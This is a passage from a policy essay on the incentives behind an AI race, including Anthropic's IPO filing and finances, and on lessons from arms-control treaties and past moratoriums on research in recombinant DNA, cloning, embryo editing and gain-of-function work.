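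If superintelligence would give the country that built it a decisive military advantage, a government that raced to build it would endanger the security and democracy it was trying to protect. China would have to treat an American project as a threat to its existence, and would have good reason to sabotage or attack the data centres before the project was finished. The advantage could be decisive only if capabilities jumped faster than other countries could respond, which would also leave little time to work out how to control the system. Losing control of a system able to defeat armies would be fatal to the country that built it. And if everything went to plan, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and voters.

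Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, and that each should hold back if it can check that the other is doing so.

The best reply to the argument that racing is self-defeating uses an example from the argument's own proponents. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese domination. A government that regards those two outcomes as equally bad will build, because 10% is less than 20%. It may accept that a race is worse than joint restraint, but it controls only its own choice, and on these figures it should hold back only if it thinks the chance of China going ahead is below 10%. The argument therefore gives both governments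 a strong reason to want a verifiable agreement, but little reason to stop before they have one.

The argument is also weaker against a race for smaller advantages. A country can want better cyberweapons, faster intelligence analysis and a stronger economy without expecting to dominate the world, and its rival has no reason to start a war over any of these. Katzke and Futerman thought in 2024 that most American policymakers wanted a general technological lead rather than superintelligence. They were pessimistic about arms control for AI in general, because military and civilian uses look alike, but expected a superintelligence project to stand out. Such a project is less likely to stand out now that companies use the models they sell to build the next ones. Countries competing for a general lead could reach superintelligence without anyone starting a separate project.

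*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects doubts that AI would give one side a decisive advantage. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them, and others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it could be decisive. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over harmless-looking data centres.

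Fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage can drive governments to race even if no such advantage exists. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American effort to beat China could push China into racing.

### What the companies have at stake

A company that slowed down alone would suffer for it long before superintelligence arrived. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026), published the day after Anthropic suggested that the world should be able to pause, reported that the company raised $65 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), because warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power.

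In October Anthropic published its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic tells investors in the filing that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The list of risks runs to 93 pages (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) and 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing of Meta, Facebook's owner (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Length is weak evidence of concern, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

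Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making clear that Anthropic will not pace its development unilaterally. The company will accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with much the same access as employees, but wants its other pacing proposals to apply to the whole industry. He also finds that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

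Anthropic says it wants the industry to slow the process its own business depends on. It may be hypocritical, or it may be in an assurance game, willing to slow down if its competitors do but not yet trusting them to. We can't tell which from the filing, because a company would write the same thing in either case.

Anthropic could probably afford a short delay of about three months. By Mowshowitz's account, it has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion, and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. But it has also committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, about six times the cash it holds. Most of that money has to come from future customers or new investors, and both will want a product that keeps up with the competition. During a two-year pause, Anthropic would have to pay for an enormous number of chips while its growth slowed.

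Selling shares will add pressure to keep racing, though perhaps less than expected. Mowshowitz notes that a special class of share will let the founders largely control Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay. Outside shareholders could not easily vote to speed the company up, but they could sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduce the wealth of employees who hold shares. OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares, at a valuation above a trillion dollars, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that safety concerns would delay the sale. Companies can therefore put off some of this pressure, though delaying a share sale does not slow any research.

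Many people outside the two companies also have money at stake. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, and that those shares make up a record third of American wealth. "Tied to" is a loose measure, but a government that ordered a slowdown would risk many voters' pensions.

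Competition from other countries adds to the pressure to race. In October 2025, researchers and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe. Roussel and colleagues report that soon afterwards the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to develop it, with more than $53 billion of investment. Opponents of the ban used the announcement to argue that an American halt would give China the lead.

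### What scientists, patients and leaders want from speed

Some people would want faster research even if there were no race. The old and the sick, who by Bostrom's reasoning have the most to gain from faster research, do not care which company's model finds a cure.

Scientists face the companies' problem on a smaller scale. Most want to know the answer to their research question, and a good AI model may help them find it sooner. They also want credit, which usually goes to whoever publishes first. A biologist who gives up the best model while a competing laboratory keeps using it may be beaten to publication and lose the credit for years of work.

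The people who run AI companies may also have a personal motive. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that for a decision-maker, building superintelligence quickly could make the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The post's author doubts that many government officials think this way, but says heads of AI companies might. Anyone who does would benefit from a cure for ageing even if a competitor found it, so the motive is a stronger reason to want superintelligence built soon than to want to build it first.

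### What would survive a rule that bound everyone?

Companies' fear of losing customers and scientists' fear of losing credit both come from comparing themselves with rivals. If a rule that nobody could evade delayed every frontier developer's use of a new model in AI research by three months, companies would mostly stop fearing that a faster rival would take their customers, since no rival would be faster. Scientists' fear of losing credit would mostly disappear too, if the rule also kept the newest models from competing laboratories.

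Even if the companies all slowed down together, their commitments would remain. Anthropic would still owe money for its compute, and its suppliers would still be counting on that money. Investors may see even a joint slowdown as bad for business. AI shares fell in the week after the four companies backed a proposal to slow down together, though investors may also have been reacting to the warnings about danger. A narrow rule would hurt companies less than a general pause, because they could keep selling their existing models and rent out chips they would otherwise have used for experiments.

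If a rule slowed only American companies, the military reasons to race would remain and might even grow stronger, because Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. A rule that slowed both countries would remove much of the fear of falling behind. Each country would still want to use existing AI in its armed forces, which such a rule would not prevent. Each would also be tempted to evade the rule if it could.

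Under an equal rule, people would still want early cures. How much that matters depends on how large one thinks the danger is. In the worked example, both sides prefer a joint slowdown partly because it is assumed to lose them nothing, but waiting could reduce the total prize. With *D* at 100, a joint slowdown would be worse than a race only if delay destroyed more than two thirds of the prize. Someone who thinks racing adds no danger would reject a joint slowdown that involved any loss. An equal rule removes the dilemma for people who worry about AI and fear their rivals, but does little to persuade people who were never worried.

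The same rule would also affect some more than others, because a freeze keeps the leader in the lead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two evenly matched states will both keep to a joint pause once the harm from a catastrophe would be 1.6 times the value of the prize. If one state is far enough ahead to have a 73% chance of winning, it will keep to the pause once the harm would be 0.4 times the value of the prize, but the follower will do so only once it would be 2.8 times. A follower that thinks the harm lies between those two figures would need something in return for pausing, such as access to the leader's technology or a share of its earnings.

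## How have states restrained dangerous weapons and chemicals?

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up and share the peaceful uses of atomic energy if every other country agreed never to build its own. The offer failed, and a nuclear arms race followed. States have since agreed to limit nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The ozone agreement has worked best, and the worst cheating was on the biological weapons ban.

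### Nuclear weapons

The American plan grew out of a report by consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections would not be enough, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and an inspector who finds one still doesn't know what it is for. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Anyone else who ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose.

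Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN, made it stricter. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. He also wanted the authority to have the "sole and exclusive right to conduct research in the field of atomic explosives", arguing that it had to know more than anyone else to tell which activities were dangerous.

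Each superpower wanted the other to go first. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans kept their bombs until a later stage. The United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then walked away early, having given up very little. The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order by requiring countries to destroy all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

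Neither government expected much from the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 American officials were negotiating only for propaganda, and that Soviet officials also valued the talks as propaganda. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway notes that in August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet proposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 warheads.

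The agreements that succeeded required less of states. From 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on inspections. These mattered because seismologists at the time could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake without visiting the site. By March 1963 the Soviet Union had accepted inspections in principle, and the dispute was over whether to allow three a year or seven.

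In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from outside their borders. All three kept testing underground, so their weapons designers lost little. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear test explosions, but it has never entered into force because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it.

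In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he wanted a test ban because he feared that the number of nuclear powers, then four, would grow to 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He feared that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, counts nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

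Much of the credit usually goes to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which states took about seven years to agree on after the UN General Assembly called for one. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides members into two groups. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, but must negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology.

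Several members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have cheated. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at sites next to those the International Atomic Energy Agency was visiting. The agency had mostly checked what governments declared, so it asked members to accept wider inspections, and many did. Libya also had a secret programme, which it gave up in 2003. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty that same year and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty permits withdrawal on three months' notice, so a member can learn a great deal about nuclear technology and then leave.

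North Korea is the only country to have joined the treaty and then built a bomb. Four of today's nine nuclear states had the bomb when Kennedy spoke, China tested one in 1964, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. This is a good record, but the difference between 25 and nine overstates what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, and was trying to win support for a test ban. American promises of protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want their own weapons. And making bomb material takes large, expensive plants that few countries could have built in secret.

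The treaty did not stop the countries that already had bombs from building more. The world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, then shrank greatly as the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow agreed to a series of limits. The last of these, New START, took effect in 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

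New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no agreed limit on their strategic nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That period would have ended in August, and by then there was still no successor treaty. Russia had offered to keep to the old limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) (roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good").

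At an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the presidents of the United States, Russia and China promised "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this "woefully insufficient", because the same three countries have held formal talks on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results. No negotiations on limits are under way. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that there were 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

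### Biological weapons

The United States gave up its biological weapons before any treaty required it to. President Nixon ended the offensive programme in November 1969, after advisers told him that germs were unpredictable on the battlefield and added little to a nuclear arsenal. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from further American work how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States would therefore lose little from a ban, which might protect it from other countries' biological weapons.

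Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Whether a laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria, for example, depends on what they are for, since testing an anthrax vaccine requires them.

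The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may hold a veto. The negotiators accepted the lack of inspections partly because the Soviet Union had long resisted them on its territory, and partly because Western governments thought biological weapons had so little military value that few states would bother to cheat.

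The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it was one of the three governments that sponsored the treaty and held its official copies. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation that worked on weapons. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists studied how to turn plague, anthrax and smallpox into weapons, and some tried to engineer antibiotic-resistant strains.

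In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, later defected to Britain and described the programme, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that it existed, after nearly twenty years of cheating. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues visited Sverdlovsk after the Soviet Union collapsed and mapped where the victims had been. In a 1994 paper in *Science* they showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

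Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If many of them believed this, the lack of inspections did harm in two ways. It let the Soviet Union hide its programme, and it left the United States unable to prove that it had ended its own. But inspections might not have reassured anyone, because a plant that makes vaccines can switch to growing pathogens for weapons, and can destroy the evidence faster than a nuclear plant could.

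From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a system of declarations and visits to check compliance. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheaters while exposing companies' trade secrets and American work on defences against biological weapons. The convention now has nearly 190 members, but as of 2026 it still has no inspectorate. The US State Department has repeatedly accused Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive biological weapons programmes, and both countries deny it.

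### Chemical weapons

In the 1925 Geneva Protocol, countries agreed not to use chemical weapons in war. The protocol did not forbid owning them, and many governments reserved the right to use them if an enemy did so first. By the 1980s the Soviet Union and the United States each held tens of thousands of tonnes of these weapons.

Formal negotiations on a full ban on chemical weapons began in 1980 and took twelve years. Several things helped in the later stages. Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish population, which made the danger plain, and the Cold War ended. The great powers also had little to gain by keeping the weapons, because troops with masks and protective suits can fight through a gas attack. Many chemical companies helped design the inspections, since they made nearly all their money from other products and did not want the public to associate them with poison gas.

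The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Members must declare and destroy any stockpiles, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verify the destruction. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants that could make weapons. Members may not trade the most dangerous chemicals with countries outside the convention, which gives those countries a commercial reason to join.

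The inspectors confirmed the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent that members had declared. No other treaty has eliminated so much of a class of weapons under international inspection. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, though both had promised to finish by 2012. They were late mainly because burning or neutralising old munitions safely was expensive and difficult.

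The system works less well on weapons that a government does not declare. In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, which then joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin again in April 2017, at Khan Shaykhun, and chlorine at Douma a year later. Syria had either hidden some sarin or made more. Chlorine is even harder to control, because industry and waterworks use it everywhere and the convention forbids only its use as a weapon.

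Syria's punishment was slow and weak. Russia used its Security Council veto to end one investigative team's mandate, and the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights only in 2021. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited the inspectors back, and the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might need checking.

The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another member's territory. No member has requested one in almost thirty years. Governments may fear that a search would find nothing, or that they would face a demand to search their own sites in return. The convention now has 193 member states, but Israel, Egypt and North Korea are not among them.

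### Ozone-depleting chemicals

For decades, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were cheap, stable and nonflammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would drift up to the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light, and destroy part of it. The companies that made CFCs had the most to gain by continuing, especially DuPont, which produced about a quarter of the world's supply, and they argued for years that the science was too uncertain to act on.

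In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Detailed negotiations began at the end of 1986 and took only nine months. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments tightened the treaty as the evidence improved. Rich countries had stopped nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010 to do the same.

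The Montreal Protocol was easier to agree on because some countries would have gained by acting alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites an estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths over many decades. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion. Even if the agency was wrong by a factor of ten, the country was better off cutting its use of CFCs whatever others did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

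Poorer countries were more reluctant to join, because they wanted cheap refrigerators and had done little to cause the problem. To bring them in, the protocol's members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the agreement and later stopped selling to them, so staying out meant losing more trade with every country that joined. In 1990 rich countries also agreed to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

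The Montreal Protocol created a market for substitutes for CFCs, and much of their development came afterwards, though people often say the protocol succeeded because substitutes already existed. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them ready within about five years if there was a market. Producers already knew roughly which chemicals would work, and the biggest could expect to profit from selling them. One family of substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments amended the protocol to cut those too.

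Under the Montreal Protocol, each country reports how much of each ozone-depleting chemical it produces, imports and exports. Scientists independently measure these gases in the air, which can reveal production that countries don't report. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

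Every member of the UN has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. According to a 2022 assessment for the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because the gases already in the air last for decades.

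### What the agreements leave to researchers

These treaties mostly limit testing, stockpiles, production or use, and they leave scientists free to do a great deal of closely related research.

| Agreement | What it limits | What researchers may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water | Design new weapons and test them underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons, by states that had none before 1967 | Peaceful nuclear research; weapons research in the recognised nuclear states |
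| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making and keeping the weapons | Study dangerous microbes for medicine and defence |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Developing, making, keeping and using the weapons | Make and study even nerve agents for medicine and protection, with a limit of one tonne per country |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Producing and consuming the listed chemicals | Use small amounts in laboratories; develop substitutes |

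Some agreements protected the freedom to do research. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty calls peaceful nuclear research an "inalienable right", and countries without the bomb would probably not have signed if they had also had to give up nuclear power and nuclear medicine.

The two conventions that ban "developing" weapons come closest to a limit on research. Development lies between studying a substance and manufacturing it, and neither convention defines the word. A scientist who makes a microbe resist antibiotics may want to test a new treatment or to defeat an enemy's medicine, and the experiment can look the same in either case. The Soviet Union used this overlap to present weapons laboratories as civilian ones.

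Research can also outlast the weapons it produced. In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical stockpile, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had invented. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The convention's members did not add Novichoks to its lists of chemicals until the following year, although using any poison as a weapon was already illegal.

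Limits on other activities can still slow research. Kennedy observed that countries that "test and test and test" end up with more sophisticated weapons, so he saw a test ban partly as a limit on what designers could learn. The 1963 ban did little to limit this learning because underground tests continued. Controlling uranium and plutonium restricts weapons research without anyone having to decide which experiments are legal, because a country without these materials can design a bomb on paper but cannot build and test it.

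Only the Baruch Plan would have taken a whole field of research away from national governments, and some writers now propose the same for advanced AI, as Rendall and colleagues note. The plan's failure is weak evidence that states would never accept such a rule, because the main public quarrels in 1946 were over the veto, inspections and who would disarm first, and Stalin wanted a bomb in any case. Baruch would have left most other atomic research open to any country with a licence, and he expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move as scientists learned more.

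## When have scientists and regulators held back research?

Limits on research itself have usually come from scientists, funding agencies and national governments rather than from treaties. These limits have ranged from a seven-month pause that no law required to bans backed by prison sentences. The bans that lasted longest mostly covered work that few people could do or few wanted to do.

### Recombinant DNA

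In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one species and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had joined bacterial genes to the DNA of a virus that can cause tumours in animals. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such DNA might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he put off further work.

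Other researchers soon moved genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg for advice. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists worldwide to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they had little evidence of danger and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

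Francis Black of Yale argued in 1973 that precautions would use up grant money and delay the control of cancer, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a 2025 history. Black thought researchers should accept some risk, even if a few people died.

The moratorium was voluntary, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed it. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. After fierce arguments, most of the scientists agreed to restart the work under strict precautions and to keep putting off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned their recommendations into guidelines. The guidelines set a level of laboratory security for each type of experiment, from ordinary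 good practice to airlocks and showers. Many experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

Congress debated several bills on recombinant DNA but passed none of them. The NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke its guidelines, which was a serious threat because it paid for most of the work. It had no such power over private companies, though most chose to comply. Some cities imposed further restrictions. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, stopped the riskier experiments for about seven months before adopting its own safety rules. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry grow there.

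The guidelines slowed some researchers down. In 1978, a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to take its work to a military laboratory in Britain for a secure enough room. Genentech, a new company, finished first by building the gene from laboratory chemicals, which largely avoided the restrictions.

The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978. In January 1980 it lowered the security requirements for many experiments with a weakened strain of *E. coli* that researchers used in about 80% of studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that scientists had by then done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. The sceptics who doubted the danger had been right, though nobody could have proved it in 1974. The guidelines have lasted nearly 50 years,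 much longer than the fear that produced them, and the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biological hazards.

Berg thought the moratorium succeeded because the scientists doing the work raised the alarm and agreed on a plan before a permanent opposition formed. They also wanted the research to continue, so they had a reason to compromise. He doubted the same approach would work where people had money at stake or deep moral disagreements.

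### Human cloning and gene-edited babies

Human cloning raised the moral disagreements that Berg had in mind. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning humans and asked privately funded scientists to hold off. Dozens of countries have since made it illegal to create a cloned baby. The United States has no national ban, though several states have banned it. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. Thirty-four countries voted against it, some because they wanted to clone embryos for medical research.

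Nobody has produced evidence of a cloned human baby in the nearly thirty years since Dolly the sheep was born. Bans on human cloning are only part of the reason. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, many cloned animals die before or soon after birth, and few people want a clone. Some researchers had hoped to clone embryos to get cells that matched a patient's own. In 2007 scientists found a way to make similar cells from adult human skin, so the bans did little to hold back medicine.

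More people might want gene editing, because some carry diseases that they do not want to pass on. A child born from an edited embryo may pass the changes, including any mistakes, to its own children. In 2015, Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, joined other scientists in urging colleagues not to start pregnancies with edited embryos. *Trust in Science*, a 2017 paper on the proposed ban, points out that they cited Asilomar as their precedent. Later that year, Congress barred the US drug regulator from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress has to renew this ban every year because it is part of the annual budget.

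In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had safer ways to keep the children of infected fathers free of the virus. Chinese regulations forbade the experiment but set no criminal penalty for it. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none had warned the public. He worked with a small team and fairly ordinary equipment, and the authorities learned what he had done only after the twins were born.

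In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo. Other governments kept their bans. A 2020 survey of national policies found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none expressly allowed it. Only 23 prohibited laboratory research on edited embryos, and most had no specific policy on it, so the technique has continued to improve.

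In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on editing embryos for pregnancy. A few months later, a new American company, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million from investors to find out whether embryo editing could be made safe. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that another company, Origin Genomics in New York, is testing its technology on cells and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

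The technical objection is also getting weaker. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes work on embryos with base editing, a newer technique that often outperforms earlier methods. Doctors already use gene editing to treat some people with inherited diseases, but KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that these patients can still pass the disease to their children. Most couples at risk can avoid passing on the disease by testing several embryos and choosing a healthy one. The bans therefore mainly harm the few couples who cannot produce a healthy embryo. A company that expected to sell only to them would have trouble justifying $30 million of investment, so some investors probably expect a larger market.

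### Gain-of-function research

Some virologists alter pathogens to find out which changes would make them more dangerous, hoping to recognise threats early and prepare vaccines. Critics of this "gain-of-function" research fear that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. In 2011 two teams reported that they had made a bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. The pause lasted a year while governments worked out safety rules.

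The US government imposed the next pause itself. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. The NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted about ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing risky proposals one at a time. The review panel saw only a handful of proposals over the next few years, and critics complained that funding agencies were deciding for themselves which ones to send.

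The pause covered only federal money. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined parts of two variants of the COVID-19 virus without first asking the NIH. The university said it did not need permission because it had paid for the experiments itself.

After the COVID-19 pandemic, many politicians suspected that gain-of-function research had caused it, though scientists still disagree about where the virus came from. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function projects, and in July 2026 his administration published a permanent policy. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH's director called it the first explicit prohibition on this kind of work.

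The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as helping a pathogen spread or evade a vaccine. Federal agencies may not fund an experiment that is likely to produce one of them and could do serious harm to society. An independent panel must review any experiment that merely might do so, normally within 90 days. Scientists and universities that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years.

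Universities that take federal money must also report dangerous experiments that someone else pays for. But the policy does not forbid privately funded work, and doing so would require a new law. It also allows research done purely on computers, including the design of new biological agents, unless certain foreign institutions are involved.

Scientists have to decide whether an experiment is dangerous before they know its result. The new US policy on high-risk pathogen research opens by stating that dangerous experiments should not go ahead "in any circumstance", but under a footnote reviewers are to weigh the risks against the possible benefits for medicine. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is meant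 to frighten people away from infectious disease research altogether. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) (roughly, "New US rules on high-risk pathogen research divide scientists") reports both views. It also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still suspended in September 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer laboratories instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. This temporary order has already stopped some projects for well over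 a year, and it began before anyone had settled exactly which experiments were too dangerous.

### Mirror life

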